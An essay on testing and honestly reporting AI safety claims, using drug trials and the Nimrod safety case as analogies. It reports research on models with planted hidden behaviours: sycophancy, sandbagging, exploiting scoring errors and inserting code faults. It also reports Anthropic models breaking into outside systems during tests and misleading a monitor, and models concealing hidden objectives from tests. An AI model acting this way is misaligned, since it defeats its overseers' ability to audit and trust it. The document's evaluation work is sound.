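To test a metric against harm, an evaluator needs to observe enough harmful events. During CAST, 89 patients died in the comparison of the first two drugs. An AI model may cause harm so rarely that the evaluator needs a very large sample. If one version causes harm in 2 of every 10,000 sessions and another in 1 of every 10,000, an evaluator needs about 235,000 sessions with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

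The answer may also apply only to the conditions tested. The review of flecainide argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result to many kinds of heart disease that the trial had not covered. Likewise, a safety score that predicted harm for one generation of models may not predict it for the next if developers change their training methods.

### 4. Add tests that differ in kind

When developers use a test to decide what to change, the test gradually stops being an independent check. Adding more questions of the same type doesn't help much, because they tend to miss the same things. Suppose two tests each miss 30% of hazardous systems. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of hazardous systems pass both tests, but if both tests miss the same systems, 30% do.

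Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, provide evidence that different methods find different faults. They built 56 AI models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. In one setup the agent could only converse with the model. In another it could also read records from the auditing tool Petri. Results for two of the behaviours were:

| Hidden behaviour | Conversation only | With Petri's records |
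|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 |

Across all the models, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and 30.9% with Petri's records. Anyone who looked only at these averages might have dropped Petri, even though it was better for finding excessive deference.

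Petri's records also distracted the agent from its own investigation. When it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. This suggests that evaluators should run different tests separately and compare the results afterwards, instead of giving all the evidence to one investigator at the start.

An independent check, such as the Petri conversations in Anthropic's study of automated researchers, is worth running only if developers don't adjust the model in response to its results. Each such adjustment makes the held-out test a little more like the tests that guided development.

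Tests that look different can also share a weakness. For example, a model might recognise both a questionnaire and a simulated office task as tests, or the same AI judge might grade both and make the same mistakes.

### 5. Plant a known hazard

The *detection rate* of an assessment is the share of hazardous systems it flags. Evaluators can estimate it by running the assessment on systems with a deliberately planted hazard. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in July 2026 that a clean assessment is only as good as its measured detection rate.

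Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and an audit never flags a sound model. If the audit detects 90% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it detects 20%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. A developer could publish "the audit found no serious problems" in either case.

Pan's argument seems right, with two additions. An assessment whose accuracy nobody has measured might be excellent, but people relying on it can't know that. The rate of false alarms also matters, because the likelihood ratio of a pass depends on it as well as on the rate of missed hazards.

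#### A cheap check

Before measuring a detection rate, evaluators can at least check that a test detects an obvious fault. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes first running its test on a published model known to behave badly, with a plan to stop if the test flagged fewer than 15% of the model's responses as misaligned. The test flagged 24% of them, and none of 400 responses from an unmodified model. This check takes little work, but it shows only that the test can detect flaws at least as obvious as that model's.

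#### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one group gives a model a hidden flaw and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one at Anthropic in 2025 with four human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its answers were scored. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming.

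Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent instead, so researchers can repeat an investigation as often as they like. The hidden behaviours it tests for range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, then another AI model judges whether any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tools.

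With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 58% of runs, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flawed models. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Audits therefore have no single detection rate, and a reported rate is useful only if the report states what kind of flaw it refers to.

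The agent also found evidence more easily than it interpreted it. Petri's summaries of one model plainly described it becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy and missed the real behaviour.

The agent in AuditBench had an easier task because it knew that there was a flaw and had ten chances to name it. However, it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable investigator might do better. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that had none.

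#### The flaw that Anthropic's audit missed

Anthropic has tested its own auditing methods in the same way. Its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview gives these results:

| Models with a deliberate flaw | Detected |
|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model, investigated by people | 1 of 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 models instructed to behave oddly | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 models trained to be subtly misaligned | 4 of 4 |
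| Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to undermine Anthropic | 3 of 3 |
| A model trained to put faults into code in particular circumstances | 0 of 1 |

The last result was the most recent when the report came out. Anthropic states that its audits had detected misaligned models in all the earlier exercises. That is true of each exercise as a whole, but the audits missed three of the ten Sonnet 3.5 models. One of the three held back its effort on research, which is relevant to the dangers the report assesses.

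Adding up the table to get a detection rate of 15 out of 19 would be a mistake, because the models, flaws and auditing methods all changed from one exercise to the next. The individual results are also weaker than they look. Detecting three flawed models out of three is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The auditors in that exercise also examined two sound models and flagged neither, which is encouraging, but two models are far too few to establish a low rate of false alarms.

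Anthropic explains the miss by saying that its audit may not detect behaviour that is rare or absent in the situations it covers. It adds that its monitoring of models in use did detect this model's harmful behaviour, and that its training monitors flagged the data used to create it. This is a fair defence of the safeguards as a whole, but it does not make the audit better at finding this kind of flaw. A clean audit of Mythos Preview is therefore only weak evidence that no such flaw exists.

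#### How far a detection rate can be trusted

A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that the way researchers build a deliberately flawed model, or "model organism", can affect the results of an audit. Training can leave traces that make the planted flaw unrealistically easy to find. It can also damage the model; one published set of flawed models scored about 86% as well as the original on a test of conversation.

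This kind of damage can make a flaw harder to find. Across 19 flawed models, Wang and colleagues found that one tool for reading a model's internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's general ability. They recommend checking that a flawed model still resembles the original in other respects before using it to judge an auditing tool.

Whether an audit catches a problem also depends on its rule for declaring one. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit of whether models have an unfair advantage on a benchmark's public questions. In simulated audits of 200 mathematics questions, the main statistical test detected a planted ten-point advantage 96% of the time. When the auditors also required a second, more cautious test to agree, the detection rate fell to 5%. The stricter rule raised a false alarm in at most 0.4% of audits, but a clean result under it was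 almost no evidence that a model had no unfair advantage.

Detection rates can also go out of date. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that audited alignment can stay roughly constant while true alignment falls, if audits become worse at finding failures as AI systems grow. No one knows whether this is happening, but a success with Claude Haiku 3.5 is poor evidence about a much more capable model. Developers would need to build new flawed models for each generation, which is a lot of work for any company that releases models every few months.

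### 6. Measure harm independently, later and elsewhere

The people who did the work should not be the only ones who decide whether it succeeded. In CAST, doctors did not know which patients were taking the drugs, and a separate board compared the deaths.

The investigators also counted every death, not only those from the irregular rhythms that the drugs were supposed to prevent. Seventeen patients on the drugs and 5 on the placebo died from other heart problems, so a narrower count would have understated the harm. Patients in both groups were about equally likely to faint, develop heart failure or survive another heart attack. An evaluator who relied on these milder events to detect danger early would have concluded that the drugs were harmless.

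Sometimes a remedy reduces one harm but causes another that nobody is measuring, as when families in Bangladesh switched from wells with arsenic to wells with more germs. Evaluators should therefore record other serious harms among the same people, and check on people nearby whom the remedy might have affected.

For AI models, later measurement often means searching records of what they did. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

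The company's first search covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents, but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four known incidents were a small test of the search, though finding all four is consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%.

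The search was not independent, since Anthropic was using its own model to examine its own models. It has since agreed to let METR, an outside evaluation organisation, investigate with access to its records and staff. Evaluators also need evidence besides a model's own account. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing the model touched was real. A record of what happened on the outside systems would not have depended on that reasoning.

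This step detects harm only after someone has suffered it, and it can take far too long when the hazard acts slowly. A count of cancers in Bangladesh would have exposed the arsenic about twenty years after people began to drink it.

### The procedure applied to an invented case

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that updates its customers' software. An early version sometimes deleted files that customers still needed. The developers built a test of 500 simulated jobs and trained the agent to ask before it deleted anything. Unauthorised deletions fell from 12% of the test jobs to 0.4%, below the 1% target, so the new version passed.

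First, an evaluator writes down the hazard as "a customer permanently loses data because the agent did something without permission". The developers' test covers only deletions.

**Step 2.** The evaluator traces how the harm happens. A file is in the agent's way, the agent removes it, nobody has a copy, and the customer loses the data. The evaluator suspects, but has not confirmed, that deletions could fall without reducing losses if the agent overwrote files instead.

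**Step 3.** The company has records for three earlier versions:

| Version | Test jobs with a deletion | Customers' losses per 100,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 30 |
| Second | 16% | 24 |
| Third | 12% | 18 |

The metric appears to predict harm very well, and if the pattern held, the new version would cause fewer than one loss per 100,000 jobs. But the developers had not trained any of the earlier versions to pass this test, so the records, like the early evidence on extra heartbeats, don't show whether the metric still predicts harm after such training. Releasing the new version for 20,000 jobs would help answer that, but three or four customers would lose data if it failed at the third version's rate.

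**Step 4.** The evaluator instead reruns 2,000 past jobs on copies of customers' files, choosing jobs in which old files were likely to be in the way. This test compares the files before and after each job, so it detects lost data however the agent lost it:

| Jobs that lost data through | Third version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 26 | 3 |
| Overwriting | 14 | 31 |
| Either | 40 | 34 |

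The gap appears at this step. Deletions fell by 88%, but the total hardly changed, and the difference of six could easily be chance. The new version asks before deleting a file but often overwrites one without asking.

**Step 5.** The company builds 30 versions of the agent to measure how well each test works. Ten have a habit of deleting files, ten have a habit of overwriting them, and ten have neither fault. The tests flag:

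| | Deleting | Overwriting | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Rerun of past jobs | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The original test flags agents that overwrite files no more often than it flags sound agents, so passing it is no evidence against overwriting, even if the test ran thousands more jobs. Passing the rerun is useful evidence against both faults, though testing ten agents of each kind gives only a rough estimate.

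**Step 6.** The developers retrain the agent to ask before any change it can't reverse and to save a copy of each file first. After release, a support team that had no part in the training counts losses for six months and finds they have fallen from 18 to 2 per 100,000 jobs. The team also looks for other kinds of harm and finds that some of the saved copies contain passwords. In 5 of every 100,000 jobs, someone without permission has opened one of those copies.

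<!-- Editor's note, not for print: Alexa Pan's original piece was not among the supplied pages; the one sentence on it follows the commission and needs checking against the original. The statement that frequent extra heartbeats predicted death in untreated heart attack survivors is background knowledge. -->

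## How to report the gap

After its first test, the company in that example could have announced that its new agent had "passed all safety tests". This would have been true, since the agent had passed the only test the company had run, but customers would have concluded that their data was safe.

A finding usually reaches the public in stages, and each writer shortens what the last one wrote. The developers' technical report might state that the agent deleted files without permission in 2 of 500 simulated jobs, against a target of less than 1%. A manager's summary leaves out the numbers and the simulation, and states that the agent met its target for deletions. The press office writes for people who have never heard of that target, so it replaces "deletions" with "safety", which covers far more than the test did. American officials did much the same when they told interviewers that Syria's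 chemical weapons were gone, omitting the word "declared".

Even a one-sentence summary of a result can be accurate if it names the target and the most important hazard the target doesn't cover. The case of Britain's Nimrod aircraft shows what can happen when the people who sign off on a result never learn what it left out.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried very hot air. A training company reprints the review's executive summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

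A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for British military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

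BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that work on them was unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had rated their risk. The two groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. Hazard H73, a fire started by the cross-feed duct, was in both. The warning then disappeared in stages:

| Stage | What readers or listeners could learn about the hazards |
|---|---|
| BAE's reports | Many were open or unclassified, including H73 |
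| Handover meetings in 2004 | BAE had finished the task properly |
| Sign-off by QinetiQ and the project team | BAE's work was acceptable |
| The project team's own ratings | H73 was "Tolerable" |

Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The customer had the reports, but the project team failed to read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. BAE later accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised in a *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, which is on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

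Haddon-Cave called the safety case a paperwork exercise because almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", having flown for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew, so they had little reason to look for dangers. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the regulator that Britain set up after the review, lists errors that a visit to an aircraft or a talk with its crew could have corrected:

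- The safety case credited the area around the duct with a fire detection and suppression system, but the area had neither.
- It described the duct as in use only when the engines were starting. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning.
- It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

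In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed.

Several kinds of failure combined here. The statements about the fire system and the duct were errors, and BAE's silence at the handover was close to deception. But the project also met its narrow target, a completed and signed safety case, so an auditor checking compliance in 2005 could have correctly reported that the Nimrod had one. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tend to check the process instead of the substance.

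### What an accurate report contains

A report needs seven items if readers are to see the gap between the target and the hazard. Here is how someone might have filled them in for the Nimrod at the time of the handover meetings in 2004, using only what BAE, the ministry or the crews already knew:

| Item | Possible entry for the Nimrod |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A fire in flight that the crew cannot reach or put out |
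| Target | Every known hazard assessed and controlled. Not met: 40% are open |
| Scope | Design documents, without a check of the aircraft's present condition or use |
| Chance of catching the hazard | Unknown, and probably low, because no crew or maintainers took part |
| Not tested | H73, fire from the cross-feed duct, among others |
| Residual risk and its owner | Unknown for the open hazards. The project team's leader is responsible for them |
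| What would withdraw the certificate | Any fuel leak near a hot pipe, or any ruptured hot-air duct |

The last entry would have mattered almost at once. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". A rule written in advance would have required someone to reopen the safety case. Without one, people who believe an aircraft is safe can easily treat a single rupture as a repair job.

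The chance of catching the hazard is the hardest item to supply, because few evaluators have measured it. Those who haven't can at least say so. Kaur's calculations show that a clean result on a few hundred prompts may barely change the odds of a rare harm, though most readers will assume it changes them a great deal.

Adding detail can make a report worse. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for being so long that trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. BAE's reports contained the open hazards, but a warning deep in a long report is little use to someone who approves it after a slide presentation. The largest hazard outside the evaluation's scope belongs in the first paragraph and in any summary that circulates separately.

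Small changes of wording also help:

| Misleading | More accurate |
|---|---|
| The system is safe | We have controlled these risks, and these others remain |
| The model has no hidden goals | We found no hidden goals, using methods that miss about half of them |
| All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated | We have closed 60 of 100 hazards, and the other 40 are listed below |
| The probability of harm is 0.4% | Harm occurred in 0.4% of our tests |

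The nuclear inspectors gave a good model for the second row when they said they were "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted nothing, because this left both answers open. Haddon-Cave took the advice in the first row from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York. He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The new name might have helped a little, but it would not have fixed QinetiQ's failure to read the reports.

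A writer can check for such faults before publishing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists ways a safety argument can fail. A step may rely on the conclusion, a key term may change meaning, or the authors may not have looked for evidence against their claim. The Nimrod's safety case fails in the first way, because its authors took the aircraft's safety for granted. "Passed all safety tests" fails in the second way if "safety" means few deletions in the laboratory but no lost data in the advertisement.

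### Results with and without safeguards

An AI model may rarely give harmful answers because it lacks dangerous knowledge, or because it has a lot of it but usually refuses to share it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, that developers should report one set of results with safeguards and one without.

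They illustrated this with four models that are now well out of date. To estimate what the models knew, they used the chemistry questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might send:

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
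| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Someone who got past o1's refusals, or stole its weights, would have a more knowledgeable assistant than Gemini, but a reader who saw only the last column would think the two models about equally safe. Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 seemed safe to offer through a controlled service as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure. The certificate should include that condition, which nobody could have derived from the refusals alone.

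The comparison is only a demonstration. The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough for the safeguarded models to answer. They also chose their thresholds for concern arbitrarily. Results for a model with safeguards also depend on how hard the testers tried to defeat them, and Bowen and colleagues want developers to report that effort as well.

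Developers may worry that publishing a high score for dangerous knowledge would tell criminals which model to attack. Bowen and colleagues would accept, as a minimum, a statement of whether the model exceeded a preset threshold, with government institutes able to test the unprotected version themselves. That seems a fair compromise, because the public would know that the capability exists and somebody outside the company could check the details.

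### What benchmark authors can state

Benchmark authors are the first to describe what a score means, and many leave out the score's limits. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 72 (34%) explicitly specified the risks involved. For 166 (79%), the main or only result was a rate of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

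The review ends in ten recommendations and a checklist for people designing a benchmark. Several of them bear directly on reporting:

- State which risks the benchmark covers, which it excludes, and what it assumes about how people will use the model.
- Call a result an "observed frequency", because "probability" suggests a forecast about real use.
- Report how severe the failures were, and justify the scale.
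- Define the property being measured, and show how the score relates to harm outside the test.

Yu and colleagues also suggest adjusting a refusal rate for how often people actually make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with request rates from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column below is recalculated from their inputs:

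| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Requests it would comply with, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | about 9,000 |

For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues print figures equivalent to about 11,500 and 1,200, which don't follow from their formula. Their general point still holds after correction, because the model would comply with about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones, even though it refuses sexual requests slightly more often. The adjustment doesn't measure harm, since 11 bad answers about self-harm could do more damage than 9,000 about sex. It is also accurate only if the model responds to real requests as it does to the benchmark's prompts.

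Better documentation helps only if somebody uses it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. The developers often did not know whether or how others used their benchmarks. Those in industry based their safety decisions on red-teaming, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. One thought that companies often publicised benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, and another feared that benchmarks gave model developers "a false sense" of safety.

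Five people, some of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, cannot represent the field. But if their experience is common, the public is seeing scores that companies themselves do not rely on, and the people best placed to correct a misleading claim never hear of it. Li and colleagues also note that benchmarks have no equivalent of the notices that warn programmers when software is obsolete. A benchmark's authors could state in advance when it expires, for example when its questions appear in training data.

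### Claims that no current test can support

Some certificates would mislead however carefully the test results were worded, because the law requires or the public expects an assurance that nobody can yet give. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. Seventeen are recent measures from at least 13 jurisdictions, and the other four are for comparison.

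A safety claim is called *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under similar conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability and can put bounds on its bias, but they are much weaker evidence that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model without one, so a pass does not help distinguish them (the likelihood ratio is 1).

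That argument is decisive only for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. A model that sometimes slips will fail some tests, so passing many varied tests should still somewhat lower the probability of a hidden objective. "Cannot verify" is right if it means that tests can't rule out a hidden objective, but not if it means that they are worthless.

Seth and Sankarapu define the *audit gap* as the difference between the access a rule's evidence requires and the access outside evaluators have. Access ranges from sending prompts, through reading documents, to inspecting the model's internal workings. They rate each rule green if evaluators can already check its claims, amber if better access arrangements could close the gap, and red if the necessary access is not widely used. Of the seven rules they discuss in detail, only Singapore's testing framework is even partly green. They rate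 California's SB-53, a law on catastrophic risks from advanced models, red.

The ratings are a rough guide. Seth and Sankarapu, for example, code the Council of Europe's AI convention as needing only tests of behaviour, which outside evaluators can already run. By their own rule it should be green, but they rate it amber. They also based their assessment of evaluators' access on agreements from 2024 and 2025, before OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine some of its training data and monitoring systems.

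#### Article 55 of the EU's AI Act

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and document adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the EU
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

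Article 55's duty to assess risks is broad, so a provider can't meet it with a benchmark score alone. But the article does not set a minimum chance that an evaluation would detect a hazard. A provider could document months of adversarial testing without anyone knowing how often such testing finds a planted flaw. The article itself also does not require an outside evaluator or a public report. A voluntary code of practice asks its signatories to use independent evaluators in most cases, but allows exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified one.

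Seth and Sankarapu rate Article 55 amber. They want legal texts to limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry, and evaluators to gain access to a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, simple classifiers applied to that activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If those rates held in real use, the absence of a flag on one response would have a likelihood ratio for deception between about 0.01 and 0.05, which is strong evidence that the response was honest. Nobody has shown that the rates would hold, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. Until they are, evaluators who report honestly on hidden objectives have to state that no available test could have ruled them out.

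### The evaluator's position

An evaluator who knows what an accurate report should contain may still be under pressure not to write it. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator and controls access to the model can hire a different one next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The body would accredit auditors, inspect their work and fine those who seriously broke its standards. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

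Repeating the work is the most useful part of this proposal, because an independent reviewer may still make little effort. QinetiQ was independent of BAE and still signed reports it had not read. Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces bring safety cases in-house, while AI reformers want outside scrutiny. A system can have both if the people who run it write its safety case and outsiders with the skill to challenge the argument review it.

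A pass is weaker evidence when the developer can choose which results to publish. Suppose each evaluator has a 50% chance of finding the flaw in a flawed model, and sound models always pass. A pass from a single evaluator then halves the odds that the model is flawed. If the developer hires three evaluators separately and publishes only a favourable report, a flawed model has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one pass, so the published pass lowers those odds by only 12.5%. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many evaluations there were. The evaluator and the developer should therefore agree before the work starts to publish the result whatever it is, and to let the developer remove only details that would help an attacker. The report should state who paid for the evaluation, who could edit the report and whether anything was left out.

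Strict terms may lead some developers to refuse outside review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme. The reviewers found important gaps, which they attributed to the state of the field rather than to the company. They worried that publishing criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases, and tried to keep their own criticism constructive. That is sensible as long as softening the tone doesn't change the findings.

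Sometimes the contract leaves out the hazard. The evaluator should ask in writing for a wider scope before starting. If the client refuses, the work may still be worth doing, but the report should open by naming the hazard and stating that nobody examined it. The British geologists who tested Bangladesh's groundwater listed the elements they had measured, and the court found that sufficient. A sentence such as "These results do not show that the water is safe to drink" would have protected villagers better, and the geologists could have written it without suspecting arsenic.

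No evaluator can list everything a study left out. A workable rule is to name any omission that a reasonable reader would otherwise assume the evaluation had covered. If the client insists on advertising the result as proof of safety, the evaluator should correct the claim publicly, and should refuse any contract that forbids such corrections. Refusing costs money, and a less careful competitor may take the job, so there is good reason for all evaluators to follow common rules.

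### Rewriting "passed all safety tests"

The software company's evaluator now has the results of the original test, the rerun of past jobs and the trial with deliberately flawed agents. The developers have not yet retrained the new version. The press office's draft reads:

> Our new agent has passed all safety tests.

An accurate statement might read:

> We want to prevent our agent from permanently losing customers' data. In 500 simulated jobs, the new version deleted files without permission in 2, which met our target of less than 1%. That test does not reliably detect overwriting. It flagged 9 of 10 agents built to delete files, but only 1 of 10 built to overwrite them. We then reran 2,000 past jobs in which old files were likely to be in the way. The new version lost data in 34 of them, 31 by overwriting. The previous version lost data in 40, so we cannot claim the new one is safer. We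 have not tested it on customers' live systems. Our head of engineering is responsible for the remaining risk. Customers who use this version should back up their files before every job. We will withdraw this statement if we change the model, or if customers report more than 18 losses per 100,000 jobs, the rate for the previous version.

The accurate version makes the release look unwise, which is probably why a press office would prefer the draft. The accurate version may also persuade the company to fix the overwriting before the release. If there is room for only one sentence, the company could write, "The new version deletes fewer files but still loses data about as often, mostly by overwriting."

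The company could have avoided a misleading claim without all that testing. When the evaluator had only a suspicion, the company could have written, "The new version passed our test for deleted files, but we have not tested whether it overwrites files."

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: the wording of Article 55, the code of practice's rule on independent evaluators, and the meanings given for "Open" and "Unclassified" come from background knowledge, not from the supplied pages, and need checking. The checklist in Yu and colleagues' appendix was not among the supplied pages; the list here draws on their recommendations. -->
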